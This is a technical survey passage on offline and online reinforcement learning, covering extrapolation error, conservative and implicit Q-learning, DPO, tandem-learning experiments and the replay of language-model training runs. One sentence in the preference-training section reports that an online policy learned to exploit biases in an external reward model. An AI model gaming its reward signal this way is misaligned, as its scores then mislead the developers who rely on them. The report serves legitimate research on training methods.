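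Partial coverage has a price in data. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, studied learners that pay a penalty for departing from a reference policy. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable score, any algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{K\,C\,h^3}{\epsilon \max\{\epsilon,\beta\}}$$

transitions on some problems, where $K$ is the number of situation–action pairs, $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The requirement grows in proportion to $C$, so halving the coverage of the best policy doubles the data needed in these hard cases.

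Performance also depends on which policies the data cover. If the three recorded actions in the game are equally common, $C$ is only 3 for the best policy, which is to stop. Plain Q-learning still fails because it compares stopping with a policy that the data don't cover. Q-learning needs coverage of every policy it might rate highly, while better algorithms can succeed with coverage of one good policy. Liu's algorithm does this by subtracting a penalty from each estimate, with larger penalties where there are fewer samples, and by giving unseen actions the lowest possible value.

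### Avoiding or discounting unseen actions

The most direct remedy is to leave unseen actions out of the maximum. In the tabular version of batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), from Fujimoto and colleagues, the target is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the dataset. In the game, going on is then worth 0.45 and the learner stops. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic environment with complete rollouts as data, this rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. That policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy from any recorded situation.

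A robot's joint movements vary continuously, so exact repeats are rare. The practical version of BCQ trains a second network to generate actions like those in the data, draws $n$ of them, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest Q value. This imitates the data when $n = 1$ and no adjustment is allowed, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when $n$ is very large and adjustments are unrestricted. In one test, BCQ far outperformed the expert that supplied its data, which acted at random 30 per cent of the time and noisily otherwise, but plain imitation did best on clean expert data.

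Conservative Q-learning (CQL) allows every action but lowers the values of those that the data don't support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, minimize

$$c\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}\, Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big].$$

The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so the first term pushes down the highest values in each situation and pushes up those of recorded actions. The second term is the usual Q-learning error, which keeps the values of recorded actions close to their targets. In the game, turning right has no target to hold its value in place, so the value keeps falling.

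If $c$ is large enough, the average Q value under the learned policy is a lower bound on the policy's true value. With CQL, Kumar and colleagues often obtained two to five times the final return of earlier methods, particularly on data from several behaviour policies. According to Levine and colleagues, however, the estimates tend to be much too low. CQL is still one of the most widely used baselines, as *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) notes.

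Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates an unseen action at all. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a separate function $V(s)$ to estimate the value of the better recorded actions in each situation. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[\,w\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\,\big],$$

where the weight $w$ is $\tau$ if $Q(s,a)$ is above $V(s)$ and $1-\tau$ if it is below. With $\tau = 0.5$ this gives the average. With $\tau = 0.9$, values above the estimate count nine times as much as values below. If two equally common actions are worth 0 and 1, $V$ is then 0.9, close to the maximum. But if only one record in ten shows the better action, $V$ is just 0.5, so weak coverage still costs something.

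The Q-network then trains towards $r + \gamma V(s')$. Finally, a policy imitates the recorded actions with weights $e^{\eta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$, where $\eta$ controls how strongly the policy favours better actions. In the game, with $\eta = 3$ and equal numbers of decisions to stop and to continue in the data, the policy stops 84 per cent of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that offline learning can improve on its data without maximizing over unsupported actions.

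### Filtered imitation as selection

One can also do without value estimates and imitate the rollouts that went well. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes the objective as

$$\sum_{\tau:\,R(\tau)>0} \mu(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\log p_\theta(\tau),$$

where $\mu(\tau)$ is the share of rollout $\tau$ in the data. If all positive rewards are 1, this is ordinary supervised training on the successes. Several methods for language models, including STaR and ReST, apply it to answers that a model wrote itself. Dropping the failures makes training stable, because the objective then has an upper limit, whereas one can push the probability of a bad rollout towards zero forever.

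The filtering step is an almost pure case of selection in Demski's sense. The candidates are the recorded rollouts, each already has a score, and choosing one doesn't change the scores of the others. A second optimization, gradient descent, then adjusts the parameters to reproduce the chosen rollouts.

Filtering can't select a rollout that isn't in the dataset, even if the dataset contains all its parts. Suppose one rollout leads from the entrance of a maze to a junction and then into a dead end, while another starts elsewhere, passes the same junction and reaches the exit. A method that bootstraps can carry the value of the exit back through the junction to the entrance. Kostrikov and colleagues found that methods without repeated bootstrapping did very poorly on maze tasks that require combining parts of rollouts in this way, whereas IQL did well.

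Filtering rollouts by outcome also favors lucky ones. If half the rollouts take a guaranteed payment of 2 and half take a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten, a filter for the highest rewards keeps only winning gambles. A policy trained on those rollouts gambles every time and earns 1 on average.

Filtered imitation is still mathematically linked to the true objective. Let $x$ be the learner's probability of a rollout divided by the behaviour policy's. The expected reward $J(\theta)$ is the average of $x R$ over the data, provided the behaviour policy can produce every rollout that the learner can. Since $x \ge 1 + \log x$, the average of $(1+\log x)R$ is a lower bound on $J(\theta)$ when rewards are not negative, and raising this bound is the same as reward-weighted imitation. At $x = 1.1$, $1+\log x$ is about 1.095, so the bound is nearly exact, but at $x = 10$ it is only about 3.3. *Proximal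 Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) credits Qin and Springenberg with this view of fine-tuning, in which the bound loosens as the model moves away from the reference policy.

### Direct preference optimization

Language models are often trained on comparisons instead of rewards. Each record contains a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model $r(x,y)$ on these pairs, then train the language model online to earn high rewards. To keep the language model near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage, they add a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two, which measures how much their probability distributions differ.

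Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and the new answers. The best policy for the penalized objective has a known form: $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two answers. The standard model of preferences makes the probability that $y_w$ wins $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Write $g(y)$ for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$ above its value under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Substituting the expression for the reward then gives the DPO loss:

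$$-\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big).$$

The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose both start at a probability of 10 per cent, and training lowers the preferred answer to 5 per cent and the rejected one to 1 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the pair. This problem is related to extrapolation error, because the data contain no information about whether those answers are any good.

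Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO trained on answers sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can fail unless a single bound on the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ holds for all policies $\pi$. Online RLHF needs this coverage condition only for policies near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because it samples from the current policy and can penalize drift directly.

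### Offline against online preference training

If the reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, online training has no extra information about human preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that online training and DPO reach the same optimum if optimization is exact and the policies and reward models can express the same set of rewards. In practice, online training usually does better.

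*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled comparison. The researchers trained 770-million-parameter policies with the same loss, a close relative of DPO's, on either fixed answers or fresh answers from the current policy. They used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak win rate, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The researchers searched more settings for the offline runs, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

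Tang and colleagues then saved all the answers and labels from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. The offline learner now had the same coverage, but this closed little of the gap with online training except on one dataset of chatbot conversations. Training on the same data in the original order reproduces the online run exactly. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the data need not match the learner perfectly. Using answers from the strong final policy didn't help much either, but pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better. When the learner was trained only to imitate the winner of each pair, shuffled data did about as well as online training, so coverage seems to explain most of the difference for this kind of filtered imitation.

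Later comparisons used newer models and other tasks. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, either on answers it wrote before training or on new answers it wrote after every update. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) used a 2.8-billion-parameter model to compare offline DPO with three rounds of writing answers, labelling them and training on them. They also randomly flipped some of the original preference labels.

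| Experiment | Measure | Offline DPO | DPO with new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | accuracy on Math500 | 53.7% | 58.7% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, instructions | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4o as judge | 39.4% | 62.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, no flipped labels | average win rate | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 30% flipped | average win rate | 49.1% | 54.4% |
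| Zhang and colleagues, 45% flipped | average win rate | 37.6% | 11.3% |

Fresh answers only partly explain the advantage of online methods. These methods also use a separate preference model, which Zhang and colleagues found judged answers more accurately than a DPO policy trained on the same pairs. When they used its estimated probabilities as softer labels for the original fixed pairs, the offline win rate rose to 68.0 per cent, closing half the gap without any new answers. Swamy and colleagues offer a compatible explanation: judging answers is often easier to learn than writing them, and online training uses a model that judges well to train one that writes well.

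The last row of the table shows the danger of relying on a judge. With nearly random labels, the preference model is poor, and each round trains the policy on more of the preference model's mistakes. *CroCo* (2026), which trains language models across several languages, reports a similar reversal without added noise. Offline DPO scored about 0.6 above the baseline, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of it. According to the paper, the online policy learned to exploit biases in an external reward model. The same reward model labelled the offline data, but the offline policy could not search for answers that the reward model overrates.

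### The influence that the learner keeps

Because the behaviour policy's parameters $\phi$ are fixed, the learner cannot add or change a record. It still affects its own updates, for example through the targets in Q-learning. If the table in the game had started with 0 for turning right, the learner would have stopped. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters by giving an offline learner another network's targets. The learner's values were no longer inflated, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. Its own targets had made the errors larger but were not their main cause.

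In other methods, the learner affects how much each record counts. IQL's imitation weights depend on its value estimates. In DPO, the gradient from a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, with $m$ as in the loss above. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when $m = 0$, and 0.05 once $m$ reaches 3, so pairs that the learner already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute little to the gradient.

DPO and imitation of a filtered dataset both have a loss that is a fixed function of $\theta$, so gradient descent minimizes the same function throughout training. Offline Q-learning is less clear-cut, because its targets still shift during training. Its objective can therefore change even when the data is fixed.

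The data may also depend on the learner's past. In the offline runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, the starting model generated all the answers, so a different starting model would have produced a different dataset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that in other projects the pairs come from an older checkpoint or another family of models. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) says such pairs can reinforce undesirable behavior of the model that generated them. If developers use each finished model to generate the next dataset, each run is offline, but the data still changes with the learner from one run to the next. Tang and colleagues therefore call an offline algorithm effectively online if its dataset is repeatedly updated.

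## Experiments that give two learners the same data

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens raised in the dark in a carousel, where one kitten walked and pulled the other past the same sights. Only the kittens that walked later distinguished a shallow edge from an apparent drop. In *Rediscovering Richard Held* (2020), Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo report that the study was hard to replicate and that a later version suggested the cause was attention rather than self-movement.

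Two neural networks are easier to match than two kittens, because a programmer can give both networks identical data in identical order and let only one choose the actions. If the other network learns less, the cause must be how the data relate to the learner, since the amount and quality of the data were the same for both.

### Tandem training on Atari games

Ostrovski and colleagues call this arrangement tandem learning. An active network plays an Atari game and stores its experience. A passive network with the same architecture and update rule, but different random starting weights, trains on the same batches in the same order. Both use Double DQN, a version of deep Q-learning in which the current network picks the best next action and an older copy estimates that action's value. Training lasts 200 rounds of a million steps each. After each round, both networks play on their own as a test,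 but the passive network's games never enter the training data.

Across 57 Atari games and in simpler control tasks, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active network. The two networks usually gave similar values to the actions that the active network took, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, their greedy policies chose different actions in more than 75 per cent of states on average.

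Suppose the active network rates left at 10 and right at 9, so it nearly always goes left. The data then contain many examples of going left and almost none of going right. Rare exploration adds few, since with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 18 actions, each action the active network doesn't prefer comes up about once in 1,800 choices. If the passive network wrongly rates right at 11, it goes right every time. An active network that made the same mistake would soon go right and add the poor result to its data.

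Disagreement doesn't always lead to failure, since many actions in a game make little difference. The passive network did well in Pong, where there are only three actions and a player can often recover from a bad one.

A variant called the forked tandem removes the difference in starting weights. Ostrovski and colleagues trained a network normally for part of the run and then copied it. They froze one copy, which kept playing, and trained the other on the data it generated. The trained copy therefore started as a good player and learned from the play of its own starting policy, but its performance still decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games.

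In the notation $H(\theta,\phi)$, $\theta$ and $\phi$ are equal at the fork, and afterwards only $\theta$ changes. The policy got worse once the data stopped changing with the learner, even though the data and the starting policy were both good.

### Bootstrapping, data and generalization

Ostrovski and colleagues tested three possible causes. One was bootstrapping, but supplying the active network's targets removed the inflated values without fixing the policy (see the previous section).

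A stronger test removed bootstrapping. In the forked set-up, the passive copy learned by ordinary supervised learning to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. Its prediction error on the recorded actions fell, but the performance of the policy that acted on those predictions collapsed. A freshly initialized network also learned to predict the recorded rewards well, but it never played better than random. The predictions were good for the actions in the data but poor for the others, and choosing an action requires comparing the two groups.

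Bootstrapping may still add to the passive copy's drop in performance. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) repeated the forked test and found that, on most games, the passive copy's performance fell less when it learned from actual rewards than when it used Q-learning. The study also measured the rank of the networks' features, which is roughly how many independent features a network uses. Passive networks had lower rank, but the difference was too small to explain how much worse they played.

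The second possible cause was the data distribution. Making the active network explore more brought the passive network's score closer to the active one's. Adding randomness to the game, by sometimes ignoring the chosen action and repeating the previous one, had no substantial effect. These results are consistent with the data distribution being a cause, because exploration adds records of actions that the active network would otherwise avoid, while randomness in the game mostly doesn't.

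A larger store of past play slowed the passive network's decline but mostly didn't prevent it. In the forked set-up, training on an endless stream of games from one frozen policy led to a faster collapse than training on a fixed store of a million transitions from many versions of the network. Variety among the policies that produced the data seems to matter more than the amount of data. Training the passive network more often on the same data made it worse, so it wasn't simply undertrained.

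The third possible cause was generalization by the network, since training it on recorded actions also changes its values for unrecorded ones. Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive network share its first layers with the active network and trained only the rest. The passive network played better the more layers it shared, and it matched the active network when it trained only its final linear layer. They also trained a passive network to copy the active network's values for every action, including those the active network hadn't taken. This greatly reduced the gap overall and closed it in some games, but not all. The effect of network size is unclear because the paper's main text and appendix disagree about the direction of the effects of width and depth.

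These tests point to extrapolation error, which arises when the network generalizes badly to cases missing from the data. The forked experiments also suggest that this error can destroy a policy that was already good. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless something such as strong regularization constrains it. Conservative and implicit Q-learning are consistent with this conjecture because both add such constraints.

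*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that performance problems were common when DreamerV3 learned passively from another learner's data. DreamerV3 learns to predict the environment and then trains its policy inside the predictions. This might be expected to help a passive learner, because the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on who took it. Across 31 tasks, the paper compared an active learner with two passive ones. A tandem learner received the active learner's batches in their original order, while the other had the active learner's complete history from the start and drew from it at random. Problems were common in both, especially the tandem learner.

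In a simple maze, only the active learner reached the goal. The states along its final path had appeared a median of 650 times in the stored data. The median for the passive learners' paths was 54.5 when the learner sampled the data at random and 37 when it trained in tandem with the active learner. All three had trained on the same experience, but only the active learner's policy stayed in states that were common in the data. Errors in the world model don't fully explain the difference, because passive learners still did worse when Chen and colleagues gave them a model equivalent to the active learner's.

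### How much of its own data a learner needs

If missing feedback causes the failure, a little feedback might fix it. Ostrovski and colleagues let both networks play, stored their data separately, and trained the passive network on a mixture of the two. The performance gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive network's training data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50 per cent. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that a passive DreamerV3 learner recovered the active learner's performance after collecting new interactions, on an adaptive schedule, equal to 6 per cent of its offline dataset.

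In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on the same batches from a shared replay buffer. The active network played 90 per cent of the episodes and the passive network played 10 per cent. Across 55 Atari games, the passive network still did clearly worse, but the gap narrowed as its share of the episodes increased.

The percentages in the two experiments measure different things. In the earlier experiment, the second network had a full store of its own games, and the percentage was how often training drew on that store. In the later one, the percentage was how much the network played. Ten per cent can therefore represent much more experience in the earlier experiment than in the later one.

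Another test by Lin and colleagues shows that training more often on a network's own past games can't easily replace having it play more. They trained groups of ten networks that took turns playing and shared all their data, so each produced a tenth of it. Then they changed the sampling so that about 55 per cent of each network's training data came from its own games, which meant that each of its own transitions came up 11 times as often as each of the others. This did not reduce the gap in performance between these networks and one that trained alone. Replaying a network's old games doesn't show what would happen if it acted on its current mistakes. The comparison isn't exact, however, because the remaining data came from nine other networks instead of one.

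Language models can benefit from training on a moderate amount of other models' data. In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) trained eight copies of a half-billion-parameter model on reasoning puzzles. In each round, every copy trained on answers to eight questions, some its own and some from the other copies.

| Questions with own answers | Questions with others' answers | Total reward over the run |
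|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 |

Training became less steady as the share of outside answers grew. Part of the benefit may come from filtering, since the copies discarded shared answers that carried no learning signal before sampling from the rest, and a copy training alone couldn't do this. So the experiment doesn't separate the effect of who wrote an answer from the effect of choosing more useful ones. The outside answers also came from models of the same kind that were learning the same tasks.

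*Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) trained a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Accuracy peaked at 81.6 per cent when the model trained only on another policy's rollouts, and at 92.7 per cent when it also trained on its own.

### Replaying a language model's training run

An entire online run can also serve as the data for a second learner. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every answer that a language model wrote during training. Their main run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems. In each of 1,000 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems and received a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the rest. It was then updated with MaxRL, a policy-gradient algorithm that gives more weight to problems the model rarely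 solves.

They then returned to the starting model and repeated the same updates on the saved answers. With perfectly repeatable arithmetic, this would reproduce the run exactly, but small numerical differences are enough to make the two models diverge. Accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics test rose at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. Weighting each word by an importance ratio (the learner's probability for that word divided by the original model's) delayed the collapse to about step 600 but didn't prevent it.

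To see why, take one problem that the original policy $\pi_\phi$ solves with probability $p$. The policy gradient subtracts $p$ from each reward as a baseline. Sheng and colleagues show that the average replay update for a learner $\pi_\theta$ is then proportional to

$$p\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\underbrace{-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi^{+}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)}_{\text{pull towards successes}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_\theta)}_{\text{push away from the original policy}}\Big],$$

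where $\pi_\phi^{+}$ is the distribution of the original policy's correct answers alone. The push comes from the baseline. When the two policies are equal, its gradient is zero, which is why subtracting a baseline is harmless on-policy. Once they differ, it can drive them further apart.

An invented example shows how a small difference grows. A model solves a problem half the time, so each wrong answer has a weight of $-0.5$. Its wrong answers go on in one of two wordings, X or Y, which are equally common and don't affect the reward. Suppose that a replayed copy has drifted and now chooses X 60 per cent of the time after the same mistake. On the saved wrong answers, half of which use X, the average update towards X is

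$$0.5 \times (-0.5) \times 0.4 \;+\; 0.5 \times (-0.5) \times (-0.6) = 0.05.$$

This makes X even more likely. On the copy's own wrong answers, 60 per cent of which use X, the two terms are $-0.12$ and $0.12$, so the update is zero. Saved correct answers have positive weights and would correct a drift in wording, but they don't show how to continue after this mistake.

Probability can also move to text outside the archive, as it does in DPO, because every recorded continuation of the mistake has a negative weight. An on-policy learner would start to produce such text and receive no reward for it. A replayed learner gets no such correction, so a small drift could plausibly grow until its answers are useless.

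Sheng and colleagues replaced the policy-gradient update with plain likelihood training, which uses no rewards and makes every saved answer more likely, whether right or wrong. On average, this reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the quantity that the baseline's push increases. In the example above, the update towards X is $0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = -0.1$, which moves the copy back towards using both wordings equally.

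With one likelihood update per saved batch, the copy followed the online run closely. The table gives the difference between their scores in percentage points, averaged over different numbers of attempts per problem (1, 2, 4 and so on, up to 32). A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct.

| Test | Average gap during the run | Final gap | Final gap without any training |
|---|---|---|---|
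| MATH-500 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 7.9 |
| AIME25, competition mathematics | 1.1 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles | 0.6 | 0.3 | 71.9 |

The run trained on logic puzzles instead of mathematics is the most persuasive case, because the model started near zero and the copy followed it through a steep rise. The match on AIME25 is less close than it looks, because the untrained model was only 2.5 points from the online run on average, and the copy's average gap of 1.1 points is nearly half of that. Likelihood replay also recovered the final performance of runs that used GRPO or RLOO, another common algorithm.

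Replaying the policy gradient can work nearly as well as training online. When Sheng and colleagues trained an image classifier with MaxRL on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, replaying the same updates gave results within 0.6 points of the online run. Likelihood replay did slightly worse on single attempts, with 56 per cent accuracy against 60. Policy-gradient replay may have worked here because a classifier makes only one choice per image. If its score for each label can change independently, adding the pull and the push cancels the learner's probabilities, so drift doesn't cause more drift. In a written answer, each word creates a new situation for the next choice, and the cancellation no longer holds in every situation.

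### The order of the batches and the last batch alone

A copy trained by likelihood tends to become whichever policy generated its current training answers. If it fitted each batch perfectly, it would always be one step behind the original model and would end up as the policy that generated the last batch, regardless of the earlier batches.

Sheng and colleagues tested this by training copies on the same archive in three orders. In the original order, the copy followed the online run. In reverse order, the copy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57 to 70 per cent in the first 100 updates, close to the online model's final score, then fell back to about 57 per cent as it trained on earlier, weaker batches. Shuffling the batches gave a result between the two. On all four tests in this comparison, the original order gave the smallest final gap from the online model and the reverse order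 the largest, even though each copy had seen every answer once.

In the DreamerV3 experiments, by contrast, the learner that sampled the whole history at random generally did better than the one that trained on the data in its original order. A learner that uses rewards can benefit from training on good and bad play together from the start without having to imitate either, whereas a learner that imitates everything has only the order of the batches to indicate which policy is better.

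The quick rise in the reversed run suggests that most of the archive is unnecessary if only the final model matters. Starting from the untrained model, Sheng and colleagues trained repeatedly on the 4,096 answers of the last batch, which is 0.1 per cent of the archive. The final gap was 0.7 points on MATH-500 and 0.8 on AIME25. For the logic puzzles, which had a separate run, training on that run's last batch left a gap of 0.9 points. On MATH-500, training on about half of the batch matched the full batch's result on single attempts. On Minerva, another mathematics test, training on 64 answers came within 0.6 points of the full batch's result.

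SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a smaller model trained on school mathematics, was an exception. Its last batch alone left a gap of 5.2 points, the last five batches left 3.0, and the last fifty left 0.9. The gap before any training was 22.6 points, so a single batch still recovered about three quarters of the improvement. A shortage of answers probably does not explain the exception, because each of its batches contained 32,768 answers, eight times as many as a Qwen batch. But each batch of either kind covered only 256 problems, so the smaller model may have needed a wider range.

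A maze-solving task outside language showed the same pattern. The online model solved 25.2 per cent of mazes on a single attempt. The copy solved 15.7 per cent after training on the last batch and 24.7 per cent after training on the last ten batches.

### Why passive Q-learning fails and imitation succeeds

The Atari and language-model results seem to conflict. Passive Q-networks failed on data from which their twins had learned to play, while passive language models recovered nearly all of the original's gains. Most tandem pairs started from different random weights, whereas the replayed language models started from the original's weights. But identical starting weights were not enough for the forked Atari networks or for the language models that collapsed under policy-gradient replay. Imitation also doesn't require a shared starting point. Sheng and colleagues trained a model of 0.6 billion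 parameters on the larger model's archive, and on two mathematics tests it nearly matched a copy trained on fresh answers from the larger model's final version.

The training objective explains more of the difference between the two learners. A Q-learner is vulnerable to extrapolation error because it has to rank unseen actions as well as recorded ones. A likelihood learner doesn't have to judge whether an unseen continuation is good. Training raises the probability of the recorded words, which lowers the total probability of the rest because probabilities must sum to one. The learner can still make mistakes and drift into unfamiliar text, but its training doesn't reward it for favoring continuations missing from the data.

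Comparisons within each study support this explanation. Training on the same language-model archive led to collapse under one objective and recovery under another. On Atari, the passive network improved greatly when it could copy the active network's values for every action. Those values gave it information about the actions missing from the recorded games.

The corresponding weakness of imitation is that it reproduces the quality of its data. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* found that Q-learning scored higher than imitation on a standard collection of recorded Atari games. In the language-model experiments, imitation worked best when the copy finished on late batches, produced when the original model was already good. Imitation would have worked much less well if the designers had given the copy only a mixture of early and late answers without marking which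 were which.

### What replay leaves out

The copy needed no rewards because the rewards had already shaped the archive. In the online run, rewards changed the model after each batch, and the updated model generated the next batch. If the original model had received no rewards and made no updates, all 1,000 batches would have come from the starting policy, and likelihood training on them would have produced no change, on average, in an identical model.

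Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into discovering a better distribution of answers, rather than into learning from it. Their last-batch results support the second half of that claim, that learning from good answers is quick once they are available. The results don't show how little computation would have been enough to find those answers. The last Qwen batch contains 4,096 answers, but the model wrote about 4.1 million while learning to produce them.

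Replay also can't show what the copy would have discovered by itself, because the copy has no influence over the archive. The original model influenced every batch after the first, so if an early update had gone differently, later batches would have contained different answers, perhaps better ones. Finding out would require running the online training again from that point.

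## Replay buffers

The archive in the last experiments was complete before the copy began to train, so the copy could not influence it. A replay buffer is an archive that a learner fills with its own experience as it trains. Each new transition $(s,a,r,s')$ goes into the buffer and, once the buffer is full, replaces the oldest one there. For each update, the algorithm draws a random batch from the buffer. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) give two reasons for using a replay buffer in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. Consecutive transitions are very similar, and random draws break up the resulting correlation between updates. Storing transitions also lets the learner use a rare experience in more than one update.

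The classic settings come from the deep Q-network (DQN), the standard form of Mnih and colleagues' Atari system. Its buffer holds the last million transitions, and DQN makes one update on a batch of 32 for every four new transitions. A transition therefore leaves the buffer 250,000 updates after it entered. Ages in the buffer are spread evenly between 0 and 250,000 updates, so the average is 125,000. A transition is used in an average of $250{,}000 \times 32 / 1{,}000{,}000 = 8$ updates, and about one in 3,000 is never used.

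Write $d^{\pi_{t-k}}$ for the distribution of situations and actions that the policy from $k$ updates ago produces. The expected distribution of the training data at update $t$ is then a mixture,

$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d^{\pi_{t-k}}, \qquad K = 250{,}000,$$

and the expected update is the average of $H(\theta_t,\theta_{t-k})$ over the same versions. Suppose the learner switches to a new policy and then keeps it. After 25,000 updates, a tenth of the data comes from the new policy. After 125,000 it is half, and after 250,000 it is all of the data.

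### Buffer size and replay ratio

The replay ratio is the number of updates per new transition, which is 0.25 for DQN. Multiplying it by the buffer's capacity gives the age of the oldest data in updates. Enlarging the buffer without changing anything else therefore makes the data more varied but also older.

In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) separated the two effects on 14 Atari games. They used Rainbow, a DQN with several later improvements, and gave every run the same number of updates. The table shows the median change in performance from the default settings.

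| Age of oldest data, in updates | Capacity 100,000 | Capacity 1 million | Capacity 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | −74.9% | −77.4% | −54.6% |
| 2.5 million | −78.1% | −56.8% | +28.7% |
| 250,000 | −70.0% | 0 (default) | +18.3% |
| 25,000 | −31.9% | +16.9% | not run |

Larger buffers generally helped, and so did fresher data, but the runs with fresher data also had more of it. With the number of updates fixed, the agent must play ten times as long to cut the maximum age to a tenth at the same capacity. The fairest comparison is between runs with the same replay ratio, because the agent plays equally long in each. At a ratio of 0.25, the results for the three capacities, from smallest to largest, are −31.9, 0 and +28.7 per cent, so the benefit of a larger buffer outweighed the harm from older data.

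With the largest buffer, reducing the maximum age from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates made the median worse. Fedus and colleagues traced this to Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games with very rare rewards. Learners that trained only on data from recent policies did not seem to find the rewards.

Plain DQN gained nothing from a buffer ten times as large (+0.1 per cent). The difference came from one component of Rainbow, the $n$-step return, which adds up $n$ recorded rewards before it uses an estimate. With $n = 3$, the target is

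$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 \max_{a} Q(s_{t+3},a).$$

Adding n-step returns, which sum several consecutive rewards, let DQN benefit from a larger buffer, and Rainbow lost that benefit when they were removed. This is odd in theory, because the rewards after the first depend on what the old policy did next. The method doesn't correct for that, so the old policy influences the learning target as well as the choice of situations. Fedus and colleagues found that noise partly explains the result, since sums of several rewards vary more and a large buffer dampens the effect of sudden changes in the data. When they made the games less random, the benefit shrank but did not disappear.

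Later systems reuse data more heavily. According to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025), replay ratios of 4 or more are now common among the best-performing systems and can greatly reduce the experience they need. At a ratio of 4, a million-transition buffer covers the same stretch of play as in DQN, but its oldest data is 4 million updates old.

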